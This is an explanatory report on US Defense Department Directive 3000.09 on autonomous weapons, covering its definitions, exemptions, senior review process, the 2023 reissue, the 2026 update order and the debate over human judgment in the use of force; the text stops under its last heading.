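# War on the Rocks commentary on DoD Directive 3000.09 and US policy on autonomous weapons

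## The directive, its versions and the writers who argued about it

DoD Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Defense Department's policy on weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no help from a person. The department issued it in November 2012 and released a revised version in January 2023. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered another update, due in early September. No new version had appeared publicly by early December 2026, so the 2023 text is the one to apply.

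Much of the argument about what the directive means has run in *War on the Rocks*, an online national security magazine that Ryan Evans founded in 2013. Its slogan is "National security. For insiders. By insiders." It advertises its writers as warriors, diplomats and scholars, and its readers as policymakers and military leaders. That description is promotional, but it fits this debate. Michael Horowitz (2025), for example, wrote *Autonomous Weapon Systems* to correct myths about a directive that his own Pentagon office had rewritten two years earlier. The articles give their authors' opinions rather than the department's position, even when an author used to speak for the department.

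### An order inside the department

A DoD directive is an instruction from the department's leaders to the rest of the department. The current version of Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), binds the whole department, including the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the military departments, the Joint Staff and the combatant commands that run operations. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks approved it without a vote in Congress, and later department leaders can rewrite or cancel it the same way.

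The directive binds program managers and commanders, but it gives people outside the department little assurance, because those it binds report to the people who can change it. Cancelling it would not free anyone from the law of war, which applies to every weapon. Horowitz relies on this point when he argues that most of the directive's requirements repeat those any US weapon must already meet.

### Who selects the target

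The directive's definitions depend on who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting means identifying a particular target or a specific group of targets for attack. A familiar example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that has been able to detect and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026), an article on the gaps in these terms, classes the Harpy as "arguably" autonomous under the Pentagon's wording.

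An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system counts as an autonomous weapon because it selects and engages targets by itself, though an operator can stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. One example is the US Navy's Phalanx, a large Gatling gun that has defended ships since 1980. A sailor normally controls it directly. When more missiles are coming in than a person can track, the sailor switches it to an automatic mode, and the gun engages them faster than any human could.

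A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It can track and identify possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer itself in at the end, provided the operator decides what to attack. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a drone that waits over an area and then dives into its target), worked like this. According to Just Security, an operator flew it for most of the mission, and it could then chase the selected target even if the data link failed. Fire-and-forget missiles also count as semi-autonomous if crews use them so that the seeker will probably find only the targets they chose when it switches on.

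The directive defines an autonomous weapon by its ability to select targets, but a semi-autonomous weapon by someone's intention to use it only on selected targets. This causes trouble because one machine can fit both definitions. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the defense company Anduril that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it as having an operator "on the loop", meaning a supervisor who can intervene, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, the operator makes the final decision on each attack. If so, the drone's users run a weapon with autonomous abilities as a semi-autonomous one, and a change of procedure could move it from one category to the other.

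It is also unclear how much the operator has to select. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. The 2023 glossary excludes general classes of targets and types such as one model of tank, so Just Security is wrong to complain that the Pentagon has not made clear whether a broad class like "any armored vehicle" would qualify. The article has a stronger example in a drone swarm that a brigade launches at a tank formation which reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes before. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the definition does not settle whether the drones may hunt for individual tanks across the area and still count as semi-autonomous.

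### What falls outside

The directive covers more than robots that kill. It applies to semi-autonomous weapons, to armed drones under remote control, and to force that is neither lethal nor kinetic. It does not apply to:

- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, such as a surveillance drone
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator guides manually, with a wire or a laser for instance
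- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The last exclusion is now the contested one. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argue that the directive defines autonomous weapons by function, so it should not matter whether a system is hardware or software. Battle-management software can merge sensor feeds, assign targets and determine when to strike. They argue that it therefore selects and engages targets in exactly the directive's sense, and that it will soon do so without an operator. They would classify any "agent" that can do this as an autonomous weapon, whether it is inside a munition or commands one.

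The reasoning holds up as an argument for changing the text, but it is less convincing as a reading of the present text, under which an autonomous weapon system must first be a weapon system. Their version would also cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction, which could include a lot of command software that nobody now thinks of as a weapon. Just Security asks only that the Pentagon say where AI agents that plan operations and propose courses of action would fall.

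### From 2012 to 2023

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the original directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Horowitz calls it the world's first policy on autonomous weapon systems. The department was not trying to slow its use of autonomy. The Federation of American Scientists noted around that time that the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, had urged the department the previous summer to use autonomy "more aggressively".

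DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department revised the terms several times after that. None of those revisions was large. In *NOTEWORTHY* (2023), a commentary on the new text, Scharre, who led the 2012 drafting group, treats the reissue of 25 January 2023 as the first major update.

That update came when it did because the department has to reissue, update or cancel each of its directives every ten years, and the 2012 text had reached that limit. Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters that "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy" had driven the release. He also wanted the new wording to produce "a common understanding both inside and outside the Pentagon", he said in Breaking Defense's *DoD's update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI's 'dramatic' future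 role* (2023). His 2025 article gives more reasons, including a decade of progress in AI and the war in Ukraine, where jamming cut the links to remotely piloted drones. The two accounts are compatible, since the department could have met the ten-year rule by simply extending the old text.

The 2023 changes were modest. By Breaking Defense's count, the directive grew from 15 pages to 24. It added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the senior review, the extra approval that some autonomous weapons need from top officials. The department also added the AI ethical principles it had adopted in 2020 and gave duties to its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, a post that did not exist in 2012. In the definition of an autonomous weapon, "human operator" became "operator", but the definition still refers to a human because the 2023 glossary defines an operator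 as a person.

Horowitz described the changes to reporters as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements". Human Rights Watch (2023), which wanted much more, agreed that the new text did not radically change the 2012 policy and called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The department expected to return to the subject. Its news service reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) that officials saw a need to update policy as AI matured.

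### The 2026 order and the text in force

Under the ten-year rule, the next decision would have been due in January 2033, but political events overtook that schedule. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that early that year the Pentagon adopted a policy requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the company that the association describes as unprecedented.

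On 5 June 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI across the military and the intelligence agencies. Section 3(a) gives the secretary of war (the administration's title for the secretary of defense) 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the directive, and requires a review every year after that. CSIS points out that the directive has never before had a fixed revision cycle tied to the state of the technology.

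The memorandum is much clearer about the update's timing than its content. The update must account for fast-changing AI, respect the chain of command and agree with the memorandum's general policy. Under that policy, agencies must eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but must also make sure that AI systems are reliable and controllable and that commanders remain accountable. The memorandum does not mention the directive's central standard, that designs must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A drafter could therefore keep or cut the 2023 text on that subject and claim to have followed the order.

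The short deadline drew objections within days. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, questioned whether the Pentagon could study the risks to its own troops in 90 days and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire. He also said an adversary might manipulate hastily fielded systems into causing an incident, and that the United States could then lose its bases or overflight rights in the country concerned.

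The deadline passed, and three months later there was still no public sign of a replacement. One could still exist, since the memorandum also provides for a classified annex and the department has been, in DefenseScoop's description, "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive. But each reissue so far has been public, and the 2023 text cancelled its predecessor by name. Until a successor does the same, the definitions, exclusions and review rules of January 2023 remain in force unchanged. Anyone relying on them for a live program should check the Pentagon's directives website first.

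### What Congress has done

Congress has not written the directive into law, but the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of modifying it. Because the notice can come after the change, the requirement does not give the committees a veto. If the Pentagon had issued its update on the last permitted day, notice would have been due by about 3 October.

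The Arms Control Association reported in July 2026 that the Senate committee that drafts the annual defense bill had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, had added a provision meant to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Congress was still working on the bill in early December, so the rules were not yet law. Outside groups were also lobbying over it. *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues for including limits in the final version. If a provision like Kelly's becomes law, the department's leaders will for the first time face a rule on this subject that they cannot rewrite themselves.

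### The contributors and their stakes

Horowitz is the most important of the magazine's contributors. He is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania and a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, and he directed the office to which the services must send requests for senior review under the 2023 version. He thinks the policy is sound but misread. He says it bans no weapon, requires no human in the loop (a person who approves each engagement) and does not restrict research or prototyping. He argues that officials who believe otherwise are holding back weapons the United States would need in a Pacific war without reliable communications.

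He is about as good a witness as there could be to what the drafters meant in 2023. But when he judges whether the process works well, he is defending his own work, and outsiders can't check much of what he says while the Pentagon discloses so little about its reviews. His article also contains some evidence against him, because it suggests a problem with the directive's drafting. He writes that many people inside the Pentagon believed the 2012 text prohibited autonomous weapons, that his office rewrote it partly to correct them, and that the belief persisted two years later.

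Jorrit Kamminga wrote for the magazine in 2022 as an ethics researcher at a company that does research on AI for defense. The company's business depends on military demand for such systems, and his job was to think about their limits. The 2012 directive was still in force when he wrote, and the AI ethical principles were a separate document, adopted two years earlier. The magazine's 2016 exchange on autonomous weapons took place four years before the department adopted any such principles. Because both predate the directive's reissue, remarks that were fair about the 2012 text may be wrong about the one in force now.

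## Deciding whether a weapon is covered and which reviews it needs

A program office that applies the 2023 directive has to classify its weapon, check it against four exemptions, test it and, if no exemption fits, get senior officials to approve it twice. Two weapons show how this works. The first is a munition like the Harpy, which flies to an area, searches for enemy radars and dives into any it finds. The second is a ship's defensive gun like the Phalanx, which a sailor can switch to automatic mode.

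### Classifying the weapon

The directive covers only the Defense Department's own weapons. Human Rights Watch objected in 2023 that this leaves out the CIA, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

If the military uses the radar hunter, the directive covers it, because its scope includes guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Its category depends on what the operator decides before launch. The weapon is semi-autonomous if the operator picks one particular radar for it to home in on, and autonomous if the operator only marks out an area and lets it attack whatever radar it finds there. Restricting that search to one model of radar would not make the weapon semi-autonomous, because a type of target is not a specific target group.

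The gun is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. It may be under manual control most of the time, but that does not make it semi-autonomous for this purpose. Scharre reads the 2023 wording to mean that any weapon with an autonomous mode must go through review, and he mentions the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot air defense systems as weapons with such modes. His reading is correct for the semi-autonomous exemption, but a weapon that doesn't qualify for that exemption can still qualify for another.

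### The four exemptions

In paragraph 1.2.d, the Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode meant for autonomous use.
2. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed platforms, or fixed installations with people in them, against attacks that leave little time to react or come in overwhelming numbers. They may select only materiel (equipment rather than people) as targets.
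3. Operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again against materiel only.
4. Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.

The gun qualifies under the second exemption because it protects a crewed ship from incoming missiles. The radar-hunting weapon qualifies under none of the four exemptions because it has an autonomous mode, attacks rather than defends, and carries explosives.

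The third exemption is new in 2023 and loose. Putting the ship's gun on an uncrewed vessel no longer requires senior approval, as it would have under the 2012 version. Scharre points out that this exemption also lacks the limit to local defense against sudden or massed attacks. In Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* (2023), Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, observed that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". In enemy territory, almost any weapon could count as defending the machine that carries it. He gave the example of a supply-carrying robot dog with an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, which usually have people inside, it could fight them so long as it did not target people.

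The same argument could exempt the radar hunter. A drone carrying several of them could be said to defend itself by destroying the radars that guide missiles toward it, provided an operator could still intervene. The drafters almost certainly did not mean to exempt this use, but their wording does not clearly rule it out.

They also widened the second exemption to include networked defense, in which the weapon and the people it protects may be in different places. Breaking Defense takes this to mean that a gun may keep firing after its link to a remote supervisor fails. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, but people could die if the system malfunctions, as Patriot launchers did in 2003. This reading is doubtful, though, because an operator-supervised weapon must be designed to let someone intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive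 does not specify whether a gun still counts as operator-supervised once its link fails.

The 2023 directive requires the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to make exempt programs document why they are exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre writes that the acquisition process previously had "no box to check." Commanders also need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemptions, so a unit can't turn a drone fielded as semi-autonomous into an autonomous one just by changing its own procedures.

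Human Rights Watch wanted to know who decides whether a weapon needs review. The directive requires the heads of the military services and defense agencies to submit such weapons, so the organizations that want a weapon make the first decision. A working group can advise them only if they ask.

### Testing that exempt weapons need too

Both weapons must pass the testing in Section 3, whatever acquisition route their programs take. Testers have to check the hardware and software, try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and look for unexpected behavior. Tests of the radar hunter would probably include decoys, radars that switch off as it approaches, and civilian radars nearby. Tests of the gun might include friendly aircraft flying in the middle of a missile raid.

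If a weapon uses AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram its autonomy algorithms with new data. Later changes to the system need new tests to make sure critical safety features still work.

The directive allows for some failures. In 2012 these measures had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while in 2023 they must "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The glossary now explains that minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) had argued, probably correctly, that testing could hardly prove in advance that a fully autonomous weapon would protect civilians in all circumstances, but the directive does not demand such proof. It gives no figure for an acceptable failure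 rate, but requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

### Two rounds of senior review

No exemption fits the radar hunter, so the service that wants it must send a request to the under secretary for policy, for the attention of the director of the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office. Three officials must approve the weapon before formal development, which starts at Milestone B (the decision to begin full engineering development) for a major program and after the preliminary design review for a smaller one. Three officials must approve the weapon again before it is fielded, or made available for operational use.

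| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Approving officials | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design allows appropriate levels of it | Demonstrations show that controls, doctrine and training allow it |
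| Failures | The design addresses and minimizes them | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests cover realistic conditions and show that engineers can correct unintended behavior quickly |
| AI | Plans exist to follow the AI ethical principles | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

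The first review also covers two requirements that would be hard for the radar hunter to meet. Its design must keep engagements within the time and area that its commander intends, and if it can't finish within those limits, it must break off or get further input from an operator. If an enemy has jammed the link to the operator, it can only break off. Its design and planned use must also account for risks to anything that is not a target.

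An approval lasts as long as the weapon stays substantially the same. If the service later retrains the munition to attack missile launchers, its target set has changed, so it probably needs both reviews again. The same goes for substantial changes to algorithms, missions, environments or expected countermeasures. An update within the approved scope needs no new review. Human Rights Watch thought the requirement to review changed weapons again might address the criticism that early armed drones were not properly reviewed because they first flew unarmed, for surveillance.

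### Waivers and exports

If war broke out before the radar-hunting weapon had its second review, the deputy secretary of defense could waive that review for "urgent military need". Any one of the under secretaries for policy, acquisition or research, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, may request the waiver. The 2012 directive listed the requesting officials with "and" instead of "or", so Scharre reads the new wording to mean that they no longer all have to agree.

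Human Rights Watch objected in 2013 that the waiver could let fully autonomous weapons go ahead without certain testing and design safeguards, and that nobody had defined "urgent need." The term is still undefined. The 2023 waiver removes the senior officials' checks, but it covers only Section 4 and the approval rule in paragraph 1.2.c. The testing in Section 3 and the services' separate duty to conduct legal reviews still apply. According to the Congressional Research Service, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 also requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver.

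The group also objected to exports. Once the United States sells an autonomous weapon, it no longer has exclusive control over it, and in 2013 Human Rights Watch warned that abusive leaders could use such weapons on their own people without fearing that soldiers would mutiny. The directive requires sales to go through the existing controls on technology security and foreign disclosure, and the under secretary for policy approves the department's position on those sales. These controls can stop a sale to an untrustworthy buyer, but they do much less if a buyer becomes untrustworthy after the sale.

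### Where the idea of a ban came from

As Horowitz says, the directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon outright, but it does exclude some weapons. If officials refuse approval, the flowchart ends with "Do not develop or field the system." Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. That would rule out a weapon that searched a whole continent for radars until it found a target, however well it recognized them. Outside the exemptions, the department may not develop or field an autonomous weapon until senior officials approve it or waive the review.

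The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, but it is easily mistaken for a ban, and people made that mistake early. In November 2012 the political scientist Charli Carpenter complained on the blog Duck of Minerva that a Defense News item about the directive was "badly titled to say the least", since the policy plainly envisaged autonomous weapons that no human could override. She said it let machines target machines and men target men, but noted that under secretaries could override its limits. A commenter added that even weapons that targeted people could go ahead with enough senior signatures. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still pointing out that US policy does not prohibit these weapons, "contrary to a number of news reports".

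Human Rights Watch read the 2012 directive as a temporary ban on lethal systems, and its 2013 review called the directive "in effect a moratorium on fully autonomous weapons with the possibility for certain waivers". The directive listed some uses of autonomous weapons, including non-lethal force against materiel, and required two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to approve anything else. Human Rights Watch treated the list as the limit on what was allowed and the approvals as waivers of that limit, while the Pentagon held that the list showed which weapons could skip an extra review.

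*Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) calls the moratorium label a mischaracterization. Kahn is right about the time limit, which came from the ordinary expiry rule for directives and had nothing to do with autonomy. But she goes too far when she writes that the policy placed no restrictions on development or use, because requiring three senior approvals is a restriction.

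Kahn also suggests that the misreading helped create Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that wants a ban. The misreading can't have started that demand, since Human Rights Watch had published a call for a ban two days before the directive came out. By 2023 the group had stopped reading the directive as a moratorium and complained instead that it placed no absolute ban on any autonomous weapon.

The same confusion had the opposite effect inside the Pentagon. Kahn reports that some leaders saw the review as a "de-facto bureaucratic barricade" to autonomous systems. Neither she nor Horowitz names an official who held this view or a program that ended because of it, so it is hard to say how much damage it did. But Scharre's account makes the claim plausible. The 2012 text set out a review without explaining how to start one or whom to ask whether a weapon needed it, and a cautious program manager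 might well have taken the lack of guidance as a refusal.

### What the 2023 reissue fixed

Most of the 2023 changes to the process deal with this problem. They gave program managers an office to write to, definitions of "formal development" and "fielding", and a flowchart that Scharre called "very helpful!" The new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group includes staff from the policy, acquisition, research, legal, testing and AI offices and the Joint Staff. It can tell a service whether a weapon needs review and help the service prepare, but it cannot approve anything.

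Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the directive's longer text might look daunting but was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light". Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots agreed that it made development easier and objected to it for that reason.

The reissue has not ended the confusion. Just Security wrote in July 2026 that "a natural reading" of the directive is that the military does not currently authorize any offensive fully autonomous weapons. But the directive explains how to get approval, so its text cannot show whether anyone has obtained it.

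### Research, prototypes and experiments

The directive mostly does not limit research, contrary to the second belief. Weapons need no senior approval until formal development, so a laboratory could build a prototype radar hunter and fire it on a test range without asking the under secretaries. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the directive "does not, does not, cover S&T" (science and technology). At the time, S&T work included the most advanced autonomous programs, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship.

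His later statement that the directive does not limit these activities "in any way" is slightly overstated. The directive covers design and testing, so engineers who ignore its requirements in the laboratory may have to redo their work before the first review. It also limits how a service can use a prototype. The 2023 definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments, but it includes prototyping efforts that put a weapon into operational use. If a commander sent ten experimental radar hunters to a war, that would count as fielding and require approval or a waiver.

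### A simple checklist

Horowitz describes the senior review as "a simple checklist, based on rules that already exist", and says it puts no undue burden on a service. The table above partly supports him. Any competent review should reject a weapon that nobody can use lawfully or has tested, and several items just refer to other department rules on safety, cybersecurity and legal review.

Even a short list of requirements can take a lot of work to meet. To confirm that the radar hunter accounts for risks to non-targets, someone has to study how it distinguishes military radars from civilian ones and what happens when it is wrong. Three senior officials must then agree at two stages, and any one of them can hold up the weapon. Horowitz called the process "a huge bureaucratic lift", according to Business Insider in January 2024. Both of his remarks can be true if the requirements are familiar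 but the work of getting them through the Pentagon is not. A program manager cares about the total delay, but neither Horowitz nor his critics say how long a review takes.

The public record doesn't settle this either. In 2019 the Pentagon told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed a senior review. The outlet later inferred that either no program had met the criteria or the department had waived the review for those that did. Going by Horowitz's own account, the services may also have avoided proposing such weapons because they thought the directive prohibited them. In any of these cases, no program had completed the review, which is the only reason it hadn't burdened a completed program.

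The department has since become less open. When campaigners asked about the record in January 2023, an unnamed official said staff were constantly discussing which weapons might need review, but he could not comment on individual systems. Congress now requires an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The committees should have received at least one by now, and it would be much better evidence than anything Horowitz or his critics have offered. The Congressional Research Service's March 2026 primer describes the requirement but gives no count of approvals. It also states that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed such weapons.

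Staffing may matter more than the length of the checklist. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 authorized positions by February 2026. The Pentagon's budget request would cut the operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's draft defense bill would write the existing review process into law and make the testing office responsible for ensuring that weapons work against adaptive enemies. If Congress passes both the cut and the new duties, even a simple checklist could take a long time to complete.

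### Software that chooses the targets

The 2026 proposal to count targeting software as an autonomous weapon would change the first step of the procedure. CSIS argues that autonomy now exists both in individual drones and in the software that coordinates them. Its main example of such software is Delta, a Ukrainian system that also combines intelligence feeds. The closest American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal program in March 2026. CSIS does not think either system yet runs the whole process from detection to attack by itself, but it expects such software to do so eventually.

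Suppose software of this kind finds a radar and assigns it to a munition, which flies to that radar and destroys it. The munition alone looks semi-autonomous, since it attacks only the target it receives. But the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person, and no person selected this target. If reviewers consider the munition and the software together, they are therefore an autonomous weapon system under the current definition. CSIS is right that people still tend to look only at the drone or missile. Reviewers could correct much of this by following the glossary, without a new definition.

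A new definition would matter more for software that serves hundreds of different weapons. If the software itself needed senior review, officials could examine its targeting logic once instead of again for every munition. They would also have to repeat the review whenever the algorithms changed substantially, which may be often. CSIS wants the United States to field such systems faster, so it would need to explain how the review could keep up. Just Security makes a more modest request, that the Pentagon clarify where AI planning agents fit among the existing categories. This would avoid that problem but leave open who checks the shared software.

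## Judging whether human judgment over the use of force is sufficient

The directive's central standard, in paragraph 1.2.a, requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to every weapon the directive covers, including those that do not require senior review. The wording did not change between 2012 and 2023, and *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) calls the phrase a centerpiece of the US position in talks at the United Nations.

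### Horowitz's reading

The directive never uses the words "human in the loop," and Horowitz says the drafters left them out on purpose. He defines appropriate judgment as an informed decision made before the use of force by a person who is accountable for it and bound by the law. That decision can come before launch, so once a commander has authorized force and an operator has launched the weapon, nobody has to approve the particular target it finds.

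The Congressional Research Service, in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), reads the standard the same way. A person must assess the environment and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. This reading must be right about individual targets, because a procedure for approving autonomous weapons would make no sense if a person still had to select every target.

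But Horowitz also adds to the text of paragraph 1.2.a, which requires a weapon's design to allow human judgment but doesn't require anyone to exercise it well. Paragraph 1.2.b requires the people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to take appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. Horowitz has since drawn much the same distinction between design and use, telling Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that the directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, while separate rules on the use of force keep people involved on the battlefield. A commander therefore can't defend a careless strike by pointing out that the weapon passed its reviews.

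### Four weapons

Horowitz applies his reading to four weapons, of which the Phalanx gun is the easiest to judge. A commander authorizes its use to protect the ship, and an operator decides when to switch it to automatic mode. The gun selects its own targets only after both decisions. The operator decides just before the shooting and can still stop the gun.

Horowitz next imagines an air-to-air missile with an AI seeker, fired where the enemy has jammed communications. A commander has already authorized force, and an operator launches the missile. It then turns on its seeker, searches with a computer vision algorithm and destroys the target it identifies, and nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz compares it to the AIM-120, a missile already in service, and says the difference is that the new seeker is smarter. This understates the change. A missile fired at a particular aircraft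 is semi-autonomous, but it is autonomous if it chooses among aircraft the pilot has never seen, in which case a person has still decided on an area and a kind of target, but nothing more specific.

The Air Force is developing uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters, with a human pilot overseeing any use of force. Horowitz imagines a more autonomous second generation that hunts enemy bombers in a war zone. A commander authorizes force and assigns the mission, and the aircraft then launches missiles at bombers as it identifies them, without an operator deciding on any launch. The last human decision could be hours old when the aircraft fires its last missile. Horowitz answers that the software will have passed rigorous tests and that the commander remains accountable.

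He is much less definite about an autonomous tank. Unless AI improves substantially, he expects it to have a narrower mission and a lot of human oversight, because it could meet so many kinds of targets and situations. He does not specify who would approve what. Presumably an operator would approve most of its shots, and so would be using it as a semi-autonomous weapon.

His rule of thumb is that the "cleaner" the battlefield, the easier it is to imagine an autonomous weapon working well without reducing human accountability. He also finds it easier to imagine algorithms that reliably recognize ships and planes than algorithms that decide whether a person is a combatant. The rule is a sensible guide to current technology, but it is not in the directive. Applying it also depends on more than whether the fighting is in the air or on land, because airspace that contains only bombers stops being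 clean when an airliner strays into it.

### The human-in-the-loop myth

Military officers have described US policy as stricter than it is. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against small drones, said that existing policy required a person in the decision cycle to authorize an engagement. Two months later General Mike Murray, then head of Army Futures Command, said that for a lethal effect against a person, "you have to have a human in that decision-making process". Breaking Defense reported this as official policy. Gregory Allen corrected all three in CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022), writing that neither the directive nor any other department policy contained such a requirement.

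Allen is right about the directive but a little harsh on Murray. Murray was explaining his own limit, which he thought was "well within our current policies". It was, because a commander can be stricter than the directive. A person who authorizes a mission is also arguably part of the decision-making process.

Pelini's mistake mattered more, since the 2012 version exempted many of the defensive weapons he worked on from senior review. But he may have been thinking of a real rule. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes a 2021 Pentagon press release about small drones, which stated that the rules of engagement still required a human in the loop. Paragraph 1.2.b makes such rules binding, so a unit may need a person's approval for each shot even though the directive does not require it.

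Horowitz wants officials to stop talking about humans "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. He thinks these phrases imply constant supervision of each engagement, which many existing weapons do not have, and confuse control of a single shot with control of a whole operation. DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, agrees and gives the example of adaptive cruise control, where the driver is in the loop if the loop includes steering, but only on the loop if it covers just speed and distance. "In the loop" also sets no minimum for what the person has to do, so it includes someone who presses "fire" whenever a red light comes on.

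### Nuclear weapons and the understanding with China

Horowitz makes an exception for nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. He finds the wording awkward but arguably justified by the weapons' destructive power. This nuclear commitment does not affect how a conventional weapon selects targets. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI powered nukes* reports that China accepted a similar principle in 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans rather than AI would decide on any nuclear use.

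According to the US, Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC after returning from the meeting that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

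The directive covers individual weapons and even single shots, while the understanding Bessent described is about launching major operations. He did not define "major" or "involved". If a commander's order counts as involvement, all four of Horowitz's weapons would comply. If a person had to take part in every decision, the Phalanx could no longer use its automatic mode. The first reading is far more likely, and it makes the understanding weaker than the directive as Horowitz reads it, because the person involved would not have to be well informed.

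### Is "appropriate" too vague?

Human Rights Watch objects that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who determines it. The objection is correct about the level but only partly fair about who decides, since three senior officials make that decision for any weapon that needs senior review.

The directive does offer designers some help. It requires controls to be readily understandable to trained operators, give transparent feedback on the system's status and come with clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The design of controls can matter a great deal. After the destroyer John S. McCain hit an oil tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors, the Navy blamed the crew. DiNapoli notes that federal accident investigators also found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely.

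An engineer could use these requirements to design a good console for the Phalanx, but they are much less useful to a commander who wants to know how many bombers one order may cover or how many hours it may last.

US diplomats defend the vagueness as deliberate. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani explain the US view that the right amount of judgment varies by system, by mission and even by function within one weapon. A defensive counter-drone system, for example, may need less human input than a loitering munition over a city. DiNapoli, citing the law professor Charlie Trumbull, adds that the law of war contains other loose standards, such as the duty to take "all feasible precautions", and that states clarify them through practice. But practice can clarify a standard only if others can see it. The Pentagon does not publish its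 decisions about particular weapons, so outsiders cannot learn from them what "appropriate" means.

### What the 2023 wording changed

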